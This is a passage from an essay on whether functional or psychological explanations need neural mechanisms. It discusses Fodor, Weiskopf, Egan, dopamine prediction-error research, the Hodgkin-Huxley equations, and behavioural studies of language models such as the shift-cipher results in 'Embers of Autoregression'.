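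Rumana finds the disputed premise in roughly the same place. Piccinini and Craver reason that nothing can happen without objects for it to happen to, so an account of what happens is incomplete unless it also describes the objects. Their critics agree that there can be no ringing without a bell, but deny that every explanation of the ringing has to describe the metal. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* also objects that Piccinini and Craver claim to say what functional analyses are, but argue for this by saying what functional analyses ought to be.

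An experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Shapiro used against the sketch argument, shows why step 5 matters. Sternberg gave people a short list of numbers to remember, then showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that the list has six numbers and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. Someone who stops at the first match will take 140 milliseconds on average when the number is on the list (three and a half comparisons) and 240 when it isn't (six comparisons). Someone who always checks the whole list will take 240 milliseconds either way. Sternberg found that people took equally long whether or not the number was on the list, and concluded that they had unconsciously checked every number.

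This explanation of why people aren't faster when the number is on the list doesn't mention nerve cells. It may be wrong, since other procedures could produce the same times, just as one multiplier could behave like another. But it would then be wrong because people don't search that way, not because it leaves out what carries out the search.

Rumana's solution is to restrict the sketch argument to one kind of question. If we ask why people in general take equally long, details that vary from brain to brain are irrelevant. If we ask for everything that made a difference to one person's answer on one occasion, we have to include the state of that person's brain. Similarly, the two-state table explains why boxes of this kind ring on every second press, but a full account of why this box rang at 12:05 would also have to mention the relay, and presumably the battery.

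### Models without matching parts

Weiskopf denies that a cognitive model must have components that match parts of the brain. One of his examples, from Cummins, is the afterimage you see on a wall after staring at a bright light, which seems to shrink as you walk towards the wall. The patch on your retina stays the same size, but an object that casts an image of a fixed size must be smaller if it is nearer, so halving the distance halves the apparent size. Cummins explained the effect by saying that people can detect whether an object is there, register its distance and the size of its image, and use these to work out how big it is. These abilities all belong to the person, and Cummins doesn't identify the parts of the brain responsible for them.

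Craver's worry was that nothing would then distinguish the real explanation from a merely possible one. Weiskopf answers that evidence can do this. If someone says that a child divides by multiplying and subtracting, we can test whether she can multiply and subtract when she isn't dividing. If she can't, the analysis is wrong. For Weiskopf, a model of how something actually works differs from a model of how it might work in how much evidence supports it, whether or not it mentions parts. He also objects that calling a model a "sketch" confuses leaving out detail, which may be harmless, with misdescribing the system, which usually isn't.

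In the later post, Weiskopf uses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the system that keeps a telephone number in mind while you dial. The model includes a store for sounds, a store for visual images and a buffer that combines information of different kinds. Each component has a causal role, and the model would be just as good if the stores were side by side, far apart or scattered through the same tissue. In most machines, by contrast, moving a part even slightly can stop the machine from working. Weiskopf concludes that psychological models describe causes but not mechanisms, because mechanisms are arrangements of parts in space.

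Piccinini replied under the post that many mechanistic models ignore spatial relations and are merely sketchier as a result. Another commenter suspected that the two sides were using different names for the same thing. This suspicion has some merit, because if a component can be any reliably detectable pattern of activity, however scattered, then Weiskopf's stores are components. Weiskopf answers that if mechanists are this permissive, we no longer learn much about how the mind is organised from the claim that it is a mechanism.

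He also has an argument, reported by Povich, that does not depend on the word. If a model were incomplete until we had explained how each of its parts works, we would also have to explain how the smaller parts mentioned in those explanations work, and so on down to basic physics. No model above that level would ever be complete. Povich replies that mechanists can require a model to identify which part of the brain does a job without requiring it to explain how that part does it, and that identifying the part lets us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different.

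The bell box supports both of them. Someone who learns that state B is a closed relay can predict what a power cut will do, which she couldn't do from the table alone. Her explanation has improved, even if she doesn't know why iron is magnetic. But this doesn't mean the table failed to explain the ringing before she opened the box. Nearly every explanation in science can be made better for some purposes by adding to it.

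### A brain circuit that adds up

Frances Egan's defence of functional explanation starts from mathematics. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain must keep some record of where it has pointed them. A network in the brainstem seems to do this. It receives brief pulses that carry the velocity of each eye movement, and it settles into a lasting state that stands for the eyes' position. In other words, it integrates:

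position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

If the eyes start straight ahead and move 10 degrees right, 4 left and 3 right, the network should end in the state for 9 degrees right.

Egan argues that knowing the network is an integrator helps us understand it better, because mathematicians understood integration long before anyone applied it to eyes. Inputs and outputs that looked like a jumble now make sense, and we can predict the outputs for untried inputs. For instance, if the network misses a pulse worth 2 degrees, every later position it records should be off by 2 degrees until something corrects the error.

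The philosopher David Kaplan proposed a stricter test. He held that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Egan thinks the integrator fails this test, even though neuroscientists know a good deal about its mechanism. In Sebastian Seung's model of the network, every unit is connected to all the others and any unit can receive the incoming pulses. Only the state of the whole network represents the position of the eyes, so the variable for eye position does not correspond to any part of the mechanism.

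A mechanist could say that a state of the whole network is an organisational feature, which Kaplan's test allows. Egan replies that the test would then require only that something in the brain realises the function, which nobody in this debate denies. She seems right that a model can explain without matching the mechanism part for part, but her example doesn't show that a model can explain without any commitment about what happens inside. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without computing them. Egan says that a system computes a function only if its physical states correspond to the numbers and its causal changes follow the mathematics. So anyone who calls the brainstem network an integrator is claiming that it goes through such states, and a neuroscientist could find that it doesn't.

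Egan also points out that a functional account may leave out facts about the environment as well as the mechanism. In Shimon Ullman's theory, the visual system works out the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it (not all in one plane), by finding the one rigid shape that fits. This works because most objects around us are rigid. Someone who understood every nerve cell involved but didn't know this about the world would not know why the calculation helps people see.

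### Functional compared with what?

Weiskopf and his opponents assume that we can tell a functional description from a structural one. In 1969 William Kalke argued, against Fodor and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that whether something is functional or structural depends on how someone has chosen to describe it.

The bell box illustrates this objection. "The relay is closed" sounds structural beside "The box is in state B", but "relay" also names what a device does, and engineers have built relays in many ways. Conversely, suppose we connect two bell boxes so that each ring of the first presses the button of the second. The second box will ring on every fourth press of the first button. If we explain this by saying that the first box is in state B and the second in state A, we are describing the mechanism of the larger device in the same words that served as a phase-one theory of the smaller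 one.

Fodor's two phases can survive this objection. He needs only a difference between a description of the states and a further description of what has them, and that difference can recur at each level. The objection does more damage to the idea that a system has a single functional organisation for psychologists to find. The box with the relay and the box with the rotating arm have the same functional states if we count only button presses as inputs, but not if we also count power cuts. Whether two systems share a psychology may similarly depend on which inputs and outputs we count, although once we have chosen those, it is a matter of fact whether they do.

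Neuroscientists' categories support Kalke too. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that anatomists divide the brain into areas partly by what those areas do, and that brain states defined by physics and chemistry alone are a "philosopher's fiction".

### Three claims about independence

It helps to separate three claims: that a functional account can explain something, that it can explain everything, and that researchers seeking a functional account may ignore mechanisms. Fodor accepted the first in 1965, writing about phase-one theories, and again in 1974, writing about laws such as Gresham's. Even Piccinini and Craver accept that functional analyses explain to the extent that they describe mechanisms accurately.

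In 1965 Fodor rejected the claim that functional accounts explain everything, because he thought phase one was inadequate without phase two. He didn't repeat the point in those terms in "Special Sciences", because that paper is about whether all the special sciences, including economics and psychology, reduce to physics. But he wrote there that the purpose of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. He also expected lower-level sciences to explain the exceptions to those laws. Someone who thought psychology explained everything about behaviour would need neither explanation. Egan says outright that a full explanation of cognition needs the mechanism. Weiskopf comes closest to disagreeing, because he thinks a psychological model can be complete without any neural counterpart. But he means complete as an account of the mind's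 functional organisation.

Deutsch defended something like the third claim when he told psychologists not to speculate about nerve endings. So did the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, whom Egan quotes as saying that psychology can proceed independently of neurophysiology. Fodor rejected it in 1965, when he argued that facts about the nervous system can refute a phase-one theory. His 1974 essay is less clear. He observed that the requirement that theories turn out to be physics "in the long run" often plays little or no role in testing them. He added that even if our brains were on the outside, where we could look at them, we wouldn't know what to look for without a psychological theory. This last remark implies that the study of mechanisms needs psychology, but not that psychology can manage without the study of mechanisms. Weiskopf explicitly allows psychologists to use brain scans and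 studies of brain damage as evidence. He says that what supports a model is a separate question from whether the model explains.

### Learning the rules of chess

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that multiple realisation doesn't justify ignoring mechanisms. Many people have thought it does, because if the same mental states could occur in a brain, a computer or something stranger, the details of any one realisation can look like a distraction.

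Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts on a beach. A pawn is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, whatever it is made of. A player thinking about strategy can ignore the material because they already know the rules. Someone who had never heard of chess would have to work out the rules by watching. On an ordinary board, the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. The shape isn't part of what makes them pawns, but it is evidence about what they do. Psychologists are in the same position as this observer, because they don't already know the rules of the mind.

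McGrath and Russin argue that both sides of the debate mistakenly assume that if mental states have many possible realisations, the study of any one of them is irrelevant to psychology. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might only implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already postulated, in which case theorists of cognition had little to learn from them. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in the opposite direction, showing that neuroscience had helped psychologists understand vision and concluding that mental states aren't multiply realised. If the shared assumption is false, Fodor and Pylyshyn can't dismiss the networks on this ground, and Bechtel and Mundale's evidence doesn't count against multiple realisation.

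Fodor and Pylyshyn would have a stronger case if psychologists had theories as exact as the bell table. A new device that realised the table would teach us nothing about it. But most psychological theories are vague about the details. Linguists may agree that people build sentences out of nested phrases and still disagree about which operations do this, or how much of the ability is innate. If a language model turned out to use nested phrases too, it would realise the linguists' theory, but researchers could still learn from it which operations are sufficient and whether a system can acquire them from examples. The networks that learned the Pizza method are a small example of this. The people who trained them knew exactly what modular addition is, but had to look inside the networks to learn that there was a second way to do it on a circle.

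The logical point doesn't depend on deep learning, and Fodor could have accepted it in 1965. Philosophers used to argue about imaginary robots and Martians, whose insides nobody could inspect. Deep learning has given them real machines that hold conversations and recognise faces, without anyone having specified in advance how they should do it. McGrath and Russin consider these networks the most plausible artificial realisations of human abilities so far, but they don't claim to have shown that any network has the same functional states as a person. If a network doesn't, its internals may be poor evidence about how people work, even if they are good evidence about the network itself.

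They also leave room for other reasons to study the mind from the top down. Some realisations may be uninformative. If every piece in a chess game were a coconut, for example, an observer would have to learn the rules from the moves.

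## Have laws of behaviour led researchers to mechanisms?

McGrath and Russin's observer used the shapes of the chess pieces as a clue to the rules. Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting with a rule about behaviour and looking for something in the brain that follows it. It makes sense to try this with rewards, because juice, warmth and praise have no more in common physically than coins and cheques do. A physiologist who studies vision, by contrast, can start with light and trace its effects inwards from the eye. Schultz (2006) observed in *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward* that the functions of rewards depend mainly on their effects on behaviour, and less directly on the physics and chemistry of the stimulus than sensory functions do.

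Whether laws of behaviour help researchers find mechanisms is partly a historical question. A law may be known before a mechanism is discovered without having helped anyone find it, and the mechanism may turn out not to follow the law.

### Blocking

Suppose food regularly follows a light, until a rat expects food whenever it sees the light. An experimenter then plays a sound along with the light and keeps giving food. When she later tests the two separately, the rat still expects food after the light but not after the sound, although food has followed the sound many times. Leon Kamin discovered this effect in the late 1960s, and psychologists call it blocking because learning about the light blocks learning about the sound. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, write that blocking ruled out the assumption that an animal will connect a cue and a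 reward whenever they occur close together in time.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains blocking. After each trial, the strength V of the association between a cue and the reward changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the reward can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, which can be thought of as the animal's prediction. The learning rate αβ depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the reward. If the learning rate is 0.3 and λ is 1, a light on its own gains 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 on the first trial. The gap between λ and ΣV is now 0.70, so the light gains 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 on the second trial and reaches 0.51, then gains 0.147 on the third and reaches 0.657.

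So far this is like Hull's formula, in which each reward closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The new part is the sum. After ten trials the light's strength is about 0.972, which leaves a gap of only 0.028 for the light and the sound to share. If the light is new, they share a gap of 1. Assuming both cues have a learning rate of 0.3, the strength of the sound grows like this:

| Trials with light and sound together | Sound, if the light is already trained | Sound, if the light is new |
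|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.468 |
| Eventually | 0.014 | 0.500 |

If each cue had its own gap, the sound would reach 0.657 after three trials in both cases, and there would be no blocking. The rule also implies that a bigger reward lets the rat learn about the sound after all. If the experimenter gives enough food to raise λ to 2 when she adds the sound, the gap is about 1.03 and the sound gains 0.31 on the first trial. Psychologists have found this effect, which they call unblocking.

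Dudhabhate and Costa report that a smaller reward, or one with different sensory properties, can also restore learning. The rule has more trouble explaining this. If the rat gets a new food that it likes as much as the old one, λ stays the same and there is no gap to learn from. The rule also doesn't explain why animals are slow to learn about a cue they have often met without reward. During those earlier exposures both λ and ΣV are 0, so nothing should change.

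Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two kinds of theory that explain blocking. In one kind, which includes Rescorla and Wagner's, the reward loses its effect because the animal already expects it. In the other, the new cue loses its effect, for example because the animal stops paying attention to it. An experimenter who knows only that the rat doesn't respond to the sound can't tell which of these happened.

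### A burst of firing that moves

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events within a trial. Their temporal-difference method continually predicts how much reward is still to come, and it learns from the error

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

where r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the future reward predicted at that time, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and let a drop of juice be worth 1. A monkey that doesn't expect juice has a prediction of 0, so when the juice arrives the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the error when the light appears is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error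 at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that many dopamine neurons (midbrain cells that release dopamine) behave in just this way. In one task, a monkey got juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come.

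The theory of learning did not at first lead researchers to these neurons. Wolfram Schultz had been publishing recordings from dopamine neurons since 1986, and Dayan, Montague and others began to connect dopamine with the temporal-difference method only in 1992. Researchers also had good reasons to study dopamine that were unrelated to the method. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that carry it, and drugs that block it slow down learning. The theory explained a pattern that Schultz had already recorded. The connection was not immediately popular. Montague recalled, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that journals rejected the initial study on primates seven times before it came out in 1996. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) proposed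 that dopamine neurons send out information about expected future events.

Researchers could then use the theory to work out what else to look for. A brain that uses the error δ needs a measure of reward, a signal for how fast the prediction is changing, a place where the two come together, and connections that carry the result to wherever the brain makes its predictions. Anatomists can check for each of these. Schultz and colleagues also made new predictions. If one light reliably comes before a second light and then juice, the neurons should respond only to the first light, and their firing should drop if the experimenter leaves out the second.

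The theory didn't fit perfectly even then. When juice came half a second late, the neurons fired less at the usual time and more when it arrived. When it came half a second early, they fired more on its arrival but did not fire less at the usual time. Taken literally, the equation implies that they should have, since the prediction set up by the light is still 1 and no second drop of juice arrives. To fit this result, a theorist has to assume that the early juice cancels the prediction.

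### Blocking in single neurons

The clearest example of a law of behaviour guiding research on the brain is an experiment by Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*. In most experiments on conditioning, a cue that the animal has learned about is also one that has often come before a reward, so it is hard to tell whether a neuron's response depends on the pairing or on the error. Blocking separates them. Waelti and colleagues first showed monkeys picture A with juice and picture B without. Then they showed A together with a new picture X, and B together with a new picture Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y came before juice equally often, but the monkeys already expected the juice when X appeared, because of A. Finally the experimenters showed X and Y separately without juice:

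| | X (blocked) | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Median time the monkeys spent licking | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons activated by this picture only, out of 85 | 0 | 39 |
| Neurons that fired less when no juice came, out of 85 | 1 | 30 |

Another 16 neurons responded to both pictures, and 30 to neither. Most of the 16 had also responded to B before it had ever come with juice, so they may just have been responding to anything that resembled a rewarded picture. The monkeys looked at all four pictures, which suggests that they saw X, but they could have paid it little attention, so the eye movements alone don't rule out the second kind of theory. The responses to the juice are more helpful. Early in the training with pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded to juice after B and Y, but only 9 of the same 38 did after A and X. The reward had lost some of its effect, as Rescorla and Wagner's rule requires.

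Researchers would have had little reason to compare X with Y without a theory in which learning depends on surprise as well as pairing. But the experiment shows only that the neurons' activity correlates with the error. The activity could have been a by-product, like the heat in the wires of the bell box.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, tested this by producing the activity themselves. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen nerve cells respond to light so that an experimenter can switch them on. Activating a rat's dopamine neurons just as a reward arrived was enough to make the rat learn about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked. The rat afterwards sought the reward more when it met the cue, and the effect lasted. In terms of the rule, the stimulation added an artificial error where the real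 one was close to 0. An added error of 0.5 would give the sound a strength of about 0.15 on the first trial.

### What the bursts teach

Steinberg and colleagues showed that dopamine neurons can drive learning, but it is less clear what a rat learns when these neurons fire. On the temporal-difference theory, the rat learns how good a cue is. It could instead learn what the cue leads to, and seek the reward because it expects that particular food. Either kind of learning would make the rat hurry to the food when it hears the cue.

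*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments designed to separate these possibilities. The experimenters activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events went together, sometimes with a reward and sometimes without one. The rats connected the cues with whatever came next, including other cues that had no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. This result seems to fit Tolman's view, since it looks like learning without reward in cells that researchers had identified with reward.

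Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made a more radical challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, arguing that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a bell rings ten times and food follows five of the rings, but food never comes without the bell. The chance of food after a ring is only a half, but an animal looking back from the food would find that the bell came first every time, which makes it a good candidate for the cause. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests and found that the results in every animal contradicted the temporal-difference account and were consistent with learning causes by looking back. If they are right, dopamine does not signal a gap between received and predicted reward at all, so the older account has a more basic mistake than leaving out some kinds of information.

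In a May 2026 review, Dudhabhate and Costa describe a still fierce dispute over whether dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. They say that one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience is that dopamine signals can closely resemble these errors, particularly on the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. But dopamine neurons elsewhere often behave differently, and the prediction-error theory has trouble even on that pathway. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release there climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when there should be no error. Theorists can explain this by assuming that predicted value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons also respond when an animal gets a different reward of the same value, as one would expect if they were involved in the kind of unblocking that Rescorla and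 Wagner's rule can't explain.

Some theorists now propose that different dopamine neurons track different sorts of value. Others think the neurons signal errors about much more than value, or that they signal how noticeable an event is, or its causes. Dudhabhate and Costa expect that researchers will either improve the temporal-difference theory considerably or give it up. (Costa is not a neutral observer, as he has published experiments in support of errors about more than value.)

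In this case the law came before the first discoveries and guided the later ones, and researchers are now revising it because of what they found. The general idea that animals learn from errors in prediction has held up better than any exact statement of what the errors are about. Dudhabhate and Costa also observe that dopamine signals mostly fit the simple temporal-difference method in tasks it can solve, and that its limits appear only when animals do something more complicated. This should worry anyone who uses a functional theory as a guide, because researchers who choose their tasks with a theory in mind may go on finding a mechanism that fits it for a long time.

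### The nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. At rest, the inside of the fibre is some 65 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an impulse it becomes positive for about a thousandth of a second and then returns. In 1952 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict this change, using measurements from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The main one is

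I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − E_K) + g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + g_L(V − E_L)

V is now the voltage across the fibre's membrane, I is the total current through it, and C is its capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium ions, sodium ions and all other ions. Each g is the maximum conductance (how easily those ions can cross the membrane at most), and each E is the voltage at which they have no net flow. The numbers n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage.

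To interpret these numbers, Hodgkin and Huxley imagined that potassium can cross at a given place only if four particles in the membrane are all in the right position, where n is the chance that any one of them is. If n triples from 0.3 to 0.9, n⁴ rises from 0.008 to 0.656, and the conductance increases 81 times. This is why the potassium current starts slowly and then climbs steeply. For sodium, three particles have to be in position (m³), and a fourth must not be blocking the way (h).

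A small rise in voltage increases m quickly. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which increases m again. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, and the voltage falls. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to experiments in which they held the voltage fixed, so that no impulse could occur. They then calculated what would happen if the voltage were free to change. The equations produced an impulse of the right shape, with a threshold, travelling at 18.8 metres per second, compared with the 21.2 they had measured in the fibre.

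Nobody had yet identified ion channels, the proteins with pores through which sodium and potassium pass. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels, and in the 1980s biologists identified the genes for the sodium and potassium channels. So for decades physiologists had a very accurate account of how conductance depends on voltage but knew little about what caused that dependence.

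Carl Craver argued in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that the equations did not yet explain the impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the formulas for n, m and h because they fitted the curves, and they warned that quite different formulas might have fitted equally well. They also wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for their picture of moving particles. Craver accepted both points. He granted that they knew something about the mechanism, such as which ions crossed the membrane and in what order, but he thought this amounted only to what he and Piccinini call a mechanism sketch.

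The philosopher Arnon Levy replied in 2014 that Hodgkin and Huxley had left out the molecules on purpose. In his view, their model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events in its membrane. The model can do this without specifying what the events are made of, just as a physicist can explain the pressure of a gas without knowing the shape of its molecules.

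The Hodgkin–Huxley equations can explain some things but not others, so Craver and Levy may both be right. The equations give a good explanation of why there is a threshold. Above a certain voltage, incoming sodium raises the voltage faster than outgoing potassium lowers it. This explanation would be just as good if the channels were made of something else. But the equations only describe precisely how sodium crosses the membrane more easily as the voltage rises, without explaining why. This is an effect in Cummins's sense, and to explain it we need to know how the channel works.

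The equations helped physiologists learn about channels, despite the warning. Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned that if voltage controls the conductance, something charged must move in the membrane when the voltage changes, and that this movement should produce a tiny current. They couldn't detect this current, but Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla did in 1973. Biologists later found that a potassium channel is made of four similar parts that each respond to voltage, which fits the n⁴ in the equations well. Some of this match was luck, because Hodgkin and Huxley had noticed that a fifth or sixth power would fit their data better and had decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

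They were less lucky with sodium. In the equations, h changes independently of m, as if the other three particles had no effect on the blocking particle. Armstrong and Bezanilla reported in 1977 that the two processes are linked, and that the channel blocks much more readily once it has begun to open. Someone who had read m and h as a description of separate parts of the channel would have been partly wrong. Because the equations still predict the impulse well, recordings of ordinary impulses would not have revealed the mistake.

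### Metal on the cortex

Gestalt psychologists, who worked mainly in Germany in the early twentieth century, held that we see wholes whose parts affect one another. We see three dots as the corners of a triangle, and how we group a row of dots depends on the spaces between them. Wolfgang Köhler, who knew a good deal of physics, compared this with physical systems, such as soap films, that settle into a pattern as a whole. He proposed that when we see a shape, electric currents spread through the visual part of the brain and form a field whose structure corresponds to that of the shape.

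In 1951 Karl Lashley, K. L. Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this by putting metal strips on a chimpanzee's cortex. Metal conducts electricity much better than brain tissue does, so the strips should have short-circuited any large pattern of voltage and distorted the field. If the chimpanzee used the field to recognise shapes, it should then have had difficulty recognising them, but it had hardly any. Fodor mentions the experiment on the second page of his 1965 essay and takes it to show that the fields could not be large-scale variations in electrical potential in the brain.

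A field theorist could reply that the strips may have distorted the field less than Lashley expected, or that the animal may have needed only a crude version of the field to recognise shapes it already knew. Köhler never accepted that such experiments had settled the matter. But Roger Sperry and his colleagues soon put wires and insulating plates into the visual cortex of cats and found that the cats could still tell similar patterns apart, which made the first reply harder to believe.

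Even if there is no such electrical field, it is not obvious what follows for the Gestalt theory of perception. Fodor raised this question himself, and thought the answer depends partly on whether psychologists may keep postulating a state when it seems unlikely, or even impossible, that any brain state corresponds to it. His rule that neurology can refute a phase-one theory does not settle the question, because the evidence from the metal strips counted against only one way the brain could realise the Gestalt theory. The parts of a scene could still affect one another through ordinary connections between nerve cells, without a large-scale field.

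So the claim that we see the parts of a figure in relation to the whole survived, along with the evidence for it, but the theory was weaker. Köhler had used the physics of currents to derive detailed predictions, such as how staring at one figure would make another seem to shift. Without the currents, Gestalt psychologists had to find another basis for these predictions or treat them as unexplained observations. They had also never supplied anything as definite as the bell table.

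The functional theory guided Lashley's search by giving him a reason to look in the visual cortex and put metal there. But the idea of an electrical field came from Köhler's comparison with physics, and the facts about how people group dots didn't require it. Those facts are compatible with so many mechanisms that ruling one out did little to identify the right one. Waelti and colleagues, by contrast, had a rule that specified when the error should be large and when it should be close to 0, so they could check individual neurons against it.

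## What can be explained about a neural network from its behaviour?

Waelti and colleagues could test a rule about learning on single neurons because they had electrodes in a monkey's brain. People who study language models, the networks behind chat programs such as ChatGPT, often have no such access. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many of the leading models keep the weights and training data private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour.

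A language model continues a text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a phase-one theory of such a model, prompts are the stimuli, the model's output is the behaviour, and the postulated states might be beliefs, preferences or strategies. "Belief" here means a functional state, one that prompts cause and that affects many different answers in a suitable way, whether or not the model is conscious of anything.

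The bell box kept its record of earlier presses inside, where an observer couldn't see it. A standard language model's record is the text of the conversation, because its parameters stay the same throughout and it computes each new token from those parameters and the text so far. A theorist still has reason to postulate states, because there are far too many possible conversations to list, and the theorist has to work out which of them have the same effect on what comes next. If two descriptions of a patient lead a model to answer every further question about the diagnosis in the same way, we can treat them as putting it in the same state, just as we grouped the box's histories of presses.

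### Curves and scores

Much of what researchers know about how models behave makes no reference to their internal states. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. A scaling law relates a model's average error in predicting text to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computing power used to train it.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a regularity of this kind within a single task. The model has to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, and the last letter of the alphabet with the first. If the alphabet runs from A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. Each replacement is trivial, but Google's Gemini 2.5 models got fewer strings right as the strings grew longer. One of the curves in the study has the form

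P = e^(−aN − bN²)

where P is the share of strings without a mistake, N is the length of the string, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the results. If b is 0, every letter carries the same small risk of a mistake. If b is greater than 0, the risk per letter grows with the length of the string. Suppose a is 0.001. With b at 0, the model would get 74 per cent of 300-letter strings right, and with b at 0.00001 it would get only 30 per cent right.

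This is an effect in Cummins's sense. The curve helps someone decide how much text to give a model at once, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes accumulate or show whether the model would do better if it numbered the letters as it went.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Knowing how a system came to be the way it is lets us predict some of its behaviour. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better in tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on hidden seeds. Someone who knew how the two birds live could have guessed this without studying their brains. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned about language models in the same way. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so a model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even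 in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "own" into "bja" and "owl" into "bjy". Someone who decodes only by shifting each letter back will be as accurate on meaningless strings of letters as on real words.

McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why a model might not:

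P(answer given message) is proportional to P(message given answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the message ends in "a bridge of their bjy". If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be 1 for "owl" and 0 for "own", and it wouldn't matter how rarely people write "a bridge of their owl". But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, the factor might be 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", which favours "owl" by 90 to 1. If "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" to end the sentence, "own" is still the more probable answer, by about 11 to 1. These figures are invented. McCoy and colleagues claim only that we should expect a model's mistakes to look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

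They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were OpenAI's leading models in 2023. They started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then swapped in unlikely words of the same length, and finally shuffled the words to get sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. It showed the same pattern in other tasks:

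| Task | GPT-4, likely answers | GPT-4, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Moving misplaced articles ("a", "an", "the") | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The theory also predicted which mistakes the models would make. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible word, both models gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. That fits Bayes' rule, because the less a model can learn from the message, the more its answer depends on which sentences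 were already likely.

GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, which people rarely use. Difficulty can't explain this gap. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order far better than into reverse order (80 per cent against 32), yet it sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, which people mention about equally often. The exception was that GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the sample of internet text that the researchers searched. They suggested that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture.

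This explains well why the mistakes follow a pattern, but it is not a phase-one theory, because it postulates no internal states. It has the limitation that Hempel found in arguments from function. We can infer from nutcrackers' need to find their seeds again that something enables them to do so, but not what it is. Still, this reasoning is easier to apply to a network than to a bird, because developers write down the task they train the network on, whereas biologists have to reconstruct the pressures on the bird's ancestors.

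### A model trained to reason

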